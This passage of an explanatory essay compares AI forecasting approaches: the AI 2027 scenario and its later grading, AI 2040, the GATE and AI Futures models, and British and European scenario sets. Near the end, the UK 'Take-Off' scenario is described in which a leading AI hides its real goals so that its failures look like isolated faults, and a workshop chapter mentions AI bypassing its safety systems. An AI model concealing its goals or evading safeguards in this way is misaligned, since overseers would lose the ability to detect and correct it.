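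The confusion reached the news after the team released a new model at the end of December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with dates from the new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030, and his mode by one or two, but comparing the old mode of 2027 with the new median of 2030 made the delay look like three years. The new model's website also showed results based on Lifland's inputs, with later dates than Kokotajlo's, and the newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's opinion.

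The team admits that it did not report its medians very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), it says that it wrote to each of the publications. One replied and denied that its article contained any mistake. The team saved some work in the spring of 2025 by leaving the date unchanged, but spent part of the following winter explaining it.

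### Readers, players and rival scenarios

Millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They don't explain where the figure comes from. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. No survey has established how many readers believed the story, laughed at it or stopped halfway. Vance had an unusual reason to be curious, since he wins the 2028 presidential election in the story, and his having read it does not show that he agreed with it or did anything differently.

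Readers can find AI 2027 engaging without being persuaded by it. Jasmine Sun, the journalist who interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news, doubts many of the predictions but likes the format and wanted to hold her own scenario-writing workshop. She mentions other critics who object to the format itself, arguing that the story hides how much people can still influence events and uses its writers' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable.

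The tabletop exercises involved fewer people much more deeply. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, so 30 of them would have 240 to 420 places. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The AI Futures Project reports that many players found the exercise helped their thinking, but people who spend four hours on a game about AGI were probably interested already. The games also begin in April 2027 of the story, after AI has become a superhuman coder, so players can change later events but can't dispute the timeline up to that point.

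The team also wanted people to write competing scenarios, and offered $2,500 for each good one. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo described most entries as very low quality. Lifland had hoped for more, given how many people had read the original. But writing a scenario takes much more work than reading one, and the team had needed half a year to write its own.

Critics of the timelines model achieved more. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal with finding real problems in it, and the team changed the model as a result. In July 2025 he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of these corrections and partly because METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The story attracted most of the readers, but a few outsiders visibly changed a published forecast by criticizing the equations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a critic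 can point out one wrong equation without having to write a better scenario. It also can't show what effect the story would have had alone, because the team published it together with the models, on an elaborate website, with the help of a popular blogger and a leader whose earlier forecast had done well.

### Grading the predictions

The story contains enough dates and figures for anyone to compare it with events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this for the first nine months. For each quantitative prediction, the team estimated a pace, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Four of the results show how much they varied:

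| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score had been 72% at the start, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the 13 in the story. Revenue was slightly ahead of the story. The team concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Some of these were easy, such as the description of how companies train AI to follow written rules, which was already true when the scenario came out. Readers commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also objected that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment,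 the most alarming part of the story, as one would grade a test score.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern compute, and the team did not want these to dominate the result, so it grouped the predictions into categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%. The plain mean of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Grouping is reasonable because the main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. But the team chose the categories for its own predictions, so it helps that it published a spreadsheet with every result.

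Some individual grades depend even more on which forecast counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the timelines model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up research is low largely because the team revised its estimate of the starting level. When METR's trial appeared after publication, the team lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

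Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. So the part of the story the team took most directly from a model was among the most accurate. This is poor evidence for starting with models, though, because companies plan data centres well in advance and anyone can see them being built.

The team treats the grade as a forecasting method. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, measures how fast the world is following it, and stretches or shortens the rest of the timeline. From publication to the start of 2027 is about 21 months, and to the end of 2027 about 33. Dividing both by the measured pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the story's takeoff to a period from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, the team arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. The method only works if the world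 is still on roughly the same path as the story, because it corrects when events happen and not which events happen.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, put the pace at 70–90% and settled on about 75%. At that speed, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. Since the earlier estimate of 65%, the team had dropped the expired predictions about benchmarks and compute from the calculation and had begun grading AI's effect on research separately for public and internal systems. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that progress had accelerated.

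In the update, the team also assesses the plot, and thinks the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. It counts the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, since the Chinese government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. The estimate that Chinese AI would be about six months behind seems roughly right. The team had extended trends for the coding chapter, but for political decisions it had mostly asked people for their best guess. Two chapters are too few to show that the difference in method explains the difference in accuracy.

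### AI 2040: a recommendation with an economic model

The team's next large scenario came out on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to slow everything down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement called it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Alexander introduced it as a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the United States and China agree to prevent a takeoff, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

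In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the team tried to predict how governments would behave and hoped that a few months would be enough to make AI safe. AI 2040 instead supposes that governments do what the team wants, and forecasts how the technical work would then go. The backcasting in SCENES worked similarly. While AI 2040 was still in progress, Lifland told AXRP that writing a scenario forces the team to decide what all the rules of an agreement would have to be.

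The story's political agreement limits AI progress and robot production, and an economic model then calculates how fast the economy grows within those limits. World GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year on average. This result feeds back into the story, where only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so governments share out the new wealth through a citizens' dividend. One reader noticed that a footnote gave the growth as "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a 1 followed by 200 zeros. That slip is easy to spot, but few readers would have known enough to object if the model had produced 200-fold growth where 20-fold was correct.

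A trend in the numbers shaped at least one term of the agreement. Kokotajlo points out in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the world's computing power would keep growing during a slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, the countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and takeoff would be even faster. The plan therefore requires them to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement breaks down.

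The economic model can't test the political assumptions. A reader of the announcement argued that American politicians would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to regulate them, an outcome missing from the scenarios the plan considers. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who such scenarios are for, and suspected that much of this one is too strange to persuade policymakers.

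The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%. If no agreement comes about, the team will not be able to grade Plan A's account of the 2030s against real events, as it did with AI 2027. Some of the plan's inputs can be tested sooner. For example, it assumes that equipment for verifying the agreement would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre, which engineers could test by building the equipment.

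## GATE and the AI Futures Model: projections computed from equations

Kokotajlo's team did not change the date in AI 2027 because doing so would have meant rewriting most of the story. In a model-first exercise, the date is an output, so a modeller can update it by changing an input and rerunning the model. The two main recent examples for AI are GATE, which covers the whole economy, and the AI Futures Model, which concentrates on AI research. Both draw heavily on Tom Davidson's 2023 model.

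### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from doing some of the world's work to doing all of it. Like Cotra, he estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that could do all of it by comparison with the human brain. He measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations, each calculation counts double.

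He then added a feedback loop. He divided AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI would gradually take them over as effective compute grew. When AI does research tasks, it adds to the total research effort, which makes software more efficient and raises effective compute again. But further improvements become harder to find, so the loop can speed up or die down depending on the inputs. One of the most important inputs is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them.

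With Davidson's own inputs, the model projected AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same equations with newer data give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The data were easy to update, but the model's structure still includes a comparison with the brain that is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

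### GATE: from investment to automation and back

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is an integrated assessment model from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its three parts calculate how much effective compute the world can buy, how much work AI can do with that compute, and how that work affects the economy.

The first part starts from the price of chips. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 and could do roughly 3 × 10²² calculations a year, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ a year. Research on hardware and software improves this. For software, the equation is

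$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta \, S^{-\phi} \, I^{\lambda}$$

where the left side is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency *S*, *I* is spending on software research, and the other letters are constants. Suppose φ is 1 and λ is 0.5. Once software has become twice as efficient, research spending must quadruple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chips help only when somebody buys them. The model also includes the wear and obsolescence of chips, at about 30% a year, and makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive, since a chip factory takes about two years to build.

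The second part converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Below a threshold *C₀* this share stays at its present level *f₀*. Above it,

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0) \, \frac{\log C - \log C_0}{\log T - \log C_0}$$

where *C* is the effective compute of the most capable system and *T* is the amount at which AI can do everything. In an invented example, *f₀* is 10%, *C₀* is 10³⁰ and *T* is 10³⁶. A system with 10³³ is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so it can do 55% of tasks. If *C₀* were 10³³ instead, the same system could do only 10%, and AI would take over the other 90% during the last thousandfold increase. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about this gap and let users choose it.

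Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left over runs "digital workers" who do them. The third part adds these to the human workforce and calculates output with a Cobb-Douglas function like the ones in climate models. The difference is in how it measures labour. GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Total labour *W* is

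$$W = \left( \int_0^1 w_i^{\,\rho} \, di \right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *wᵢ* is the work done on task *i* and ρ is negative. If ρ is −1, this is the harmonic mean. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on half of all tasks. If people stay in their old jobs, *W* merely doubles, because the other half of the tasks hold it back. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, *W* quadruples. With 90% of tasks automated, the increases are tenfold and a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes late, and it depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. GATE offers only the two extremes, with free movement as the default.

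Higher output pays for more chips and research, which raise output further. GATE calculates how much the world invests by assuming a planner who knows how AI will develop and divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner tries to make people's long-run consumption as valuable as possible. Users see yearly paths for world output, consumption, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do. According to the AI Futures Project, the median inputs lead to AGI in 2034.

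GATE's economic results are extreme. In its default scenario, world GDP grows 23% in 2027, a figure highlighted by *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper. Epoch AI later discussed the simulation's finding that the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The optimal level is this high because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year.

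Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The result could equally mean that GATE makes full automation too easy or too certain. Optional settings allow for both problems. One makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors benefit from their discoveries, and another makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible. Both reduce investment. But comparing GATE with real investment can't show which explanation is right, because no real planner exists. Erdil and colleagues note that they also can't calculate wages, prices or interest rates, which economists could have checked.

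GATE's other stated limitations push its results in different directions. The model leaves out the supply of training data, which may make its projected automation come too early, and regulations that could keep AI out of some professions. It also leaves out AI's effect on scientific progress outside AI, which may make its projected growth too low. It does not distinguish office work from physical work, although AI has progressed more slowly at physical tasks, and it assumes that no new kinds of job appear. Nobody can add up these errors to determine whether GATE's projections are too fast or too slow overall.

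The planner's path may also not be the best one, because a computer finds it by improving a guess step by step, and this method can stop at a path that is only better than similar ones. The paper's appendix still contains a bracketed drafting note with a suggestion to explain what, if anything, the team did to prevent this.

### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

The simpler of the two timelines models published with AI 2027 made its forecast without modeling the economy. It extrapolated METR's time horizon until AI could handle the tasks required of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that could do as much as a leading company's programming staff would if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The model then shortened the remaining time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

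In one version, every doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

$$t_n = d \, (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10d \, (1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10*d*. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon doubles infinitely many times within 50 months, so it becomes infinite after a little over four years.

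The starting point hardly matters on such a curve. Suppose AI needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. From a start of 15 minutes this takes 9.4 doublings, and from a start of one second it takes 19.2:

| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

An AI that starts out 900 times worse arrives 49 months later on the ordinary exponential path but only 12 months later on the other path.

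This was a central part of titotal's criticism in June 2025. The blogger argued that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the result and that the team had not justified it enough. The team corrected other faults that titotal had found but kept the idea of ever-shorter doubling times. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. An ordinary exponential trend would never reach that point, because its time horizon is always finite.

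In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, team members and a reader discussed a simple model in which steady improvement in an AI's rate of progress makes its time horizon shoot up to infinity without any sudden breakthrough. Suppose an AI starts a task 10 points ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person makes more progress per hour. If the person gains 2 points an hour and the AI gains 1, the person catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI's rate improves to 1.5, the horizon is 20 hours. At 1.9 it is 100 hours, at 1.99 it is 1,000, and at 2 the person never catches up.

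The reader, a physicist, was not persuaded. He argued that people don't keep progressing at a steady rate for decades, and that research on AI shows diminishing returns to longer running times. He also pointed out that a programmer might spend only about 10 years of a career programming, so an AI with a reliable 10-year horizon would already be superhuman, and ordinary exponential growth can reach 10 years. The team's argument gives a good reason to expect doublings to get shorter eventually, but the forecast depends on them shortening by 10% each time and on this having already begun, and the argument doesn't show either.

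### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single model, whose three stages follow the order of events in the AI 2027 scenario.

The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. To estimate when this will happen, the model extends METR's trend and adjusts it because companies may not be able to keep adding chips and staff at the present rate, AI may speed up research, and doublings may get shorter. A user who disagrees that doublings may get shorter can select an ordinary exponential instead.

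The second stage is about what the team calls *research taste*, the ability to choose a research direction, pick promising experiments and learn from the results. An automated coder can write the code for an experiment almost at once, but the company still needs computing power to run it. With better taste, the company gets more useful results from the same number of experiments. This stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can replace the whole research staff.

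In the third stage, AI improves AI without human help. Whether this speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI's research speed doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. To double the speed once more, AI must then do 2^(1/r) times as much research as it did for the previous doubling. But it now works twice as fast, so the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is

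$$b = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. AI 2027's takeoff forecast used an *r* of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which give *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78. In the new model, the median-case figures correspond to an *r* of about 0.79 and a *b* of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better taste is the only thing that changes.

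If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with a *b* of 0.7 and 13 years with a *b* of 1.2. Progress in the full model is faster than the 13-year figure suggests, because companies also keep buying chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. In 38% of them successive doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027's model.

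The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR measured the time horizons, and the team estimated how quickly research taste improves from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other skills. It had much less evidence for the time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo's median was three years, and Lifland's was about 125. With doublings of five and a half months, their median estimate at the time, getting from three years to 125 would take about two and a half years, or less if doublings get shorter. The equations did not resolve this disagreement, but they made it possible to locate. They couldn't do that for considerations outside the model, where Lifland thought the biggest difference between the two men was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents were improving.

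Both men weighed the model's output against their own judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition favoured an earlier date than the model's median, but he kept the median because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

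### Why the dates moved by three to five years

With Lifland's median inputs, the old timelines model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got shorter and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years between the first and last of these dates roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
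| New estimates for the time horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments now limits software progress | 1 year |

Two faults in the old model explain much of the first row. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, it would also permanently double the rate of software improvement, even though discoveries become harder to make. The team had not realised that its equations implied this. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. It assumed that an AI halfway there, on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, would provide half of the final speedup, also on a logarithmic scale. If the final speedup were 16-fold, research would already be four times faster at the halfway point. About half of this overestimate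 came from a bug, and the other half from the team's choice of this method.

AI's measured time horizon at an 80% success rate had also grown more slowly than expected, but this explains only 0.6 of the five years. The rest came mainly from rethinking the equations and assumptions. This is a mixed result for model-first work. The team could find and correct the faults and measure how much each one had mattered, which is almost impossible with a story. But it had published a date that was years too early by its own later reckoning, and for the first eight months the equations had made that date look better supported than it was.

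### What changed when the team ran it again

Three months later, the dates moved back. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported these medians for the automated coder:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The team had switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four months and Lifland to four and a half. These changes were based on data, although choosing which years of a trend to extend always takes some judgement.

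Kokotajlo also made a much more subjective change. Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. Because the change is explicit, a reader who rejects it can work out roughly how much of the shift remains.

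The update in August moved the dates only slightly earlier, but it changed the method. The team had become uneasy about relying on the time horizon, partly because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder arrives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project gives most weight to uplift and offers a simplified version that anyone can calculate by hand. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the waiting time is

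$$t = D \, \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

where *u₀* is today's uplift, *u_AC* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04 today, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. With his other figures and a doubling time of three and a half months, it would be November 2027.

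A reader of the update questioned inferring from a speedup that AI can replace programmers, since a tool can make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without them. The fuller model partly addresses this by representing which coding tasks AI can do at all, but the simple formula does not.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share the model's assumptions about future computing power. The team acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. It tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before he chose his.

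Writing the AI 2040 scenario also helped the team notice something missing from the model. Earlier versions let AI benefit from a software discovery immediately, although a company must first train a new system with it. The team began to simulate these training runs explicitly, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. The exercise was still model-first in that no plot constrained the dates.

The August update also clarified that, from then on, the team's date for each milestone would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or a company decides to slow down, the milestone arrives later, but the forecast hasn't failed. This makes the forecasts more useful for comparing policies but harder to grade. It also makes them closer to projections in the IPCC's sense.

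### Who can take part

Both teams put their models on websites where people can change the inputs. In Epoch AI's GATE playground, users can alter settings, such as how much compute full automation needs, see new charts immediately, and save and compare several runs. The AI Futures Model's home page shows the five inputs that affect its results most, so a sceptic can replace Kokotajlo's guess with another one. When Kokotajlo himself assumed ordinary exponential growth, the model projected the automated coder five years later, in 2034, or in 2030 if doublings took about four months.

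Such users can change the numbers but not the structure. Someone who expects workers to retrain slowly, for example, has to choose between GATE's two extremes. To change the equations, a person must understand them and then either persuade the team or build another model. The people who have influenced these models are therefore mostly specialists. Economists and forecasters including Tyler Cowen, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Kokotajlo commented on GATE, and Epoch AI published a review of it by the economist Ben Golub, who expected it to "make a real impact". Titotal had no official role in AI 2027 but could read the equations and run the code.

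Ordinary comments on the AI Futures Model had less effect. One reader argued that METR tests AI with basic tools and that better tools would let AI handle longer tasks, so an automated coder might need a shorter measured horizon. The team replied that METR had since tried other tools, that some adjustment would still be reasonable, and that it had not considered the effect big enough to prioritize. Readers also disagreed about how to judge forecasters who revise their conclusions. A physician compared the model to the ones doctors use for a prognosis and approved of the team changing its conclusions when the model improved. Another reader lost some trust in the team after seeing the date move from 2027 to 2031.

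A European venture capitalist who admired the work said that well-educated friends gave up on it immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. The AI Futures Project replied that it had not aimed for as wide an audience as with AI 2027, and that the earlier website, with its story and interactive charts, had worked far better than expected. It added that it deliberately puts much less effort into spreading its work than into making it good. The difference in audience therefore partly reflects the team's aims, so it isn't a fair test of whether stories attract more people than equations.

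Erdil and colleagues intended GATE for officials, among others, and suggest using it to study subsidies for AI research, taxes on hardware or limits on large training runs. The AI Futures Model can now estimate what happens if an agreement restricts computing power. Neither the GATE paper nor the AI Futures Project's 2026 updates gives an example of an official who used the results. Officials comparing policies would also need to know how a government could impose a limit on training runs and whether other countries would respect it, but in both models the user enters that limit as a number.

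## British, OECD and European AI scenarios built from lists of uncertainties

Civil servants who want to know whether a policy will still work in 2030 need several different futures to test it against. The British government, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and a European think tank have each produced a set of AI scenarios, and all three started with a list of drivers rather than a plot or an equation. The British and European teams then decided which states each driver could reach, chose a few combinations and wrote a story for each.

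Listing the combinations should keep a group from settling on its favourite story, because the list includes futures nobody would have proposed. But the list soon contains far more futures than anyone can write up, so the result depends heavily on how the authors choose which ones to discard.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The first British set is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Officials developed it in 2023, quickly enough to feed into that November's AI Safety Summit. The cover is dated January 2024, but the government published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and government contributed through workshops and peer review.

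The team collected 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, which are very important factors whose outcome is unknown. These were capability, ownership and access, safety, the extent of use, and geopolitics. The team then reduced each factor to two extremes. For capability, these were AI that only responds to requests under human oversight and AI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Five factors with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

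To shorten the list, the team used *morphological analysis*, which lists every combination of states and removes the inconsistent ones. The team checked each state against every state of the other factors, for a total of 40 pairs. Each pair occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair can remove a quarter of them. In a hypothetical example, experts rule out open access with high safety, low capability with wide use, and strong international cooperation with low safety. The first rule leaves 24 combinations, the second 18 and the third 12.

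The team was left with 13 combinations, so a handful of such judgements may have been enough. Its chapter on method gives the totals but doesn't list the pairs the team ruled out, so a reader who disagrees with one of the judgements can't reverse it and see which futures return. Experts then voted for the five combinations that seemed most diverse and interesting, which is a reasonable way to choose test cases but doesn't show how likely they are.

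Striking out impossible pairs is also a weaker test than cross-impact balance, the method Schweizer applied to the SRES storylines. Morphological analysis keeps any combination in which no pair of states is impossible, but cross-impact balance can reject some of these combinations.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a longer list for the scenarios it published in July 2025. It described each future with nine yes-or-no parameters, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then used consistency rules and judgement to reduce these to about ten types and then to five scenarios. The Centre prints four of its exclusion rules as examples, and these alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210.

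An invented set of four rules with the same result shows how so few can remove so much:

| Invented rule or rules | Parameters involved | Combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research without advanced AI | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| One forbidden combination of three other parameters | 3 | 7 of 8 |
| No treaty without inspections, and no treaty without trust | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| No rule | 1 | 2 of 2 |

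Multiplying the last column gives 3 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 210.

One of the Centre's printed rules, on open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), does not match the explanation given for it. The rule as printed and the rule as explained remove the same number of combinations, so counting them can't reveal the mistake. But they remove different combinations, so anyone rebuilding the set would have to guess which version the authors meant. Readers can at least find the problem because the rule was printed.

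### What members of the public made of the first British set

Members of the public saw the British scenarios after experts had decided what would happen in them. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations and held two workshops, one in person and one online. Participants first discussed how much safety, capability, use and constraints mattered. They then looked at summaries of the five scenarios, considered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each, and revisited their priorities. In the second workshop, they discussed who should act on the main risks and opportunities.

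The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They held the government and regulators responsible for it, and for protecting jobs. Their views on the five scenarios varied more:

| Scenario | What happens | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source models cause accidents and help criminals | Largely plausible; some felt it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public turns against them | Inevitable, including the backlash |
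| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some made for malicious use | Somewhat plausible if regulation is poor |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general AI spreads quickly through the economy | Divided on plausibility |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than investors hoped | Preferred, but divided on plausibility |

The preference for "AI Disappoints" is hard to interpret. The scenarios exclude any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. Most of the team's experts thought good outcomes would require government action, so the team left out benign futures. A participant choosing among five troubled futures will naturally prefer the one in which the least happens. But the facilitators explained this design, and participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the design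 probably doesn't explain all of their caution.

The wording may also have mattered, because the participants were probably responding to a more frightening version of "Knife Edge" than the one in the published summary. The summary describes a system so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. The chapter on the workshops describes one that may be able to bypass its safety systems, and it quotes a participant who feared that.

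The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the workshops were too small and too rushed. They were more open than the SRES website consultation, though, because participants didn't need to know the research literature. The results went into a separate chapter as advice to policymakers, so the workshops are evidence of what people thought of the stories and of AI, not of what stories the public would have written.

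### The update of June 2026

After three years of AI progress made the first set of scenarios look dated, the Government Office for Science rewrote all five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to the workshops. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Anton Korinek, who had also commented on GATE.

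The update has six critical uncertainties, because the team separated the effect on jobs from adoption. A company can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each:

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
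| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In two of the scenarios, AI has a capability of 3, which means it can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In "Augmented Growth", laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In "Transformation Economy", most firms automate the roles that people can do remotely, only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. A labour ministry would need very different plans for these two futures, but it could not tell from a forecast of AI capability alone which one to expect.

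The team also corrected scores that hadn't fitted the original stories. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for adoption, although AI can't displace large numbers of workers unless many firms use it. Its successor, "Transformation Economy", scores 5. The safety score fell from 4 in "Knife Edge" to 1 in its successor, "Take-Off". The original scenarios had passed a consistency test, expert votes and peer review with the old scores, which suggests that reviewers paid more attention to the prose than to the numbers. One inconsistency remains in the update, where an annex gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for access but the scenario itself has a 3.

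Other changes in the scores are less significant than they appear because the scale also changed. "AI Wild West" scored 3 for capability, while its successor, "Open Frontier", scores 1. In the first set, the bottom of the scale was AI that only responds to requests. In the update, a 1 means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026 and writes nearly all code.

"Augmented Growth" is the only completely new scenario, and the team added it to balance risks with opportunities. It does not quite follow the rule against UK policy, because its security depends on safety standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK. It is hard to describe countries cooperating on AI if one of the likely participants has to do nothing. The SRES team had a similar difficulty when it had to describe a rich, low-carbon world without climate policy.

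"Take-Off" shows how a story can explain scores that seem to conflict. According to the update's annex, people use AI less when they don't trust its security, yet this scenario combines the lowest score for security with a 4 for adoption. In the narrative, adoption is high because the United States and China are racing each other, and because the leading AI system hides its real goals so well that its failures look like isolated faults. People therefore adopt a system that they wrongly believe is under control. The table has no separate column for how secure people think AI is, so a group that relied on the scores might have discarded this combination as inconsistent.

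### Numbers without a model

The British team did not compute its scenarios with a model. It used METR's time horizons as one source among many and warned that they measure structured tasks such as programming better than ordinary, messier work. Without a model, nobody had to make the figures agree with one another. The introduction says the time horizon at a 50% success rate grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months, whereas an annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

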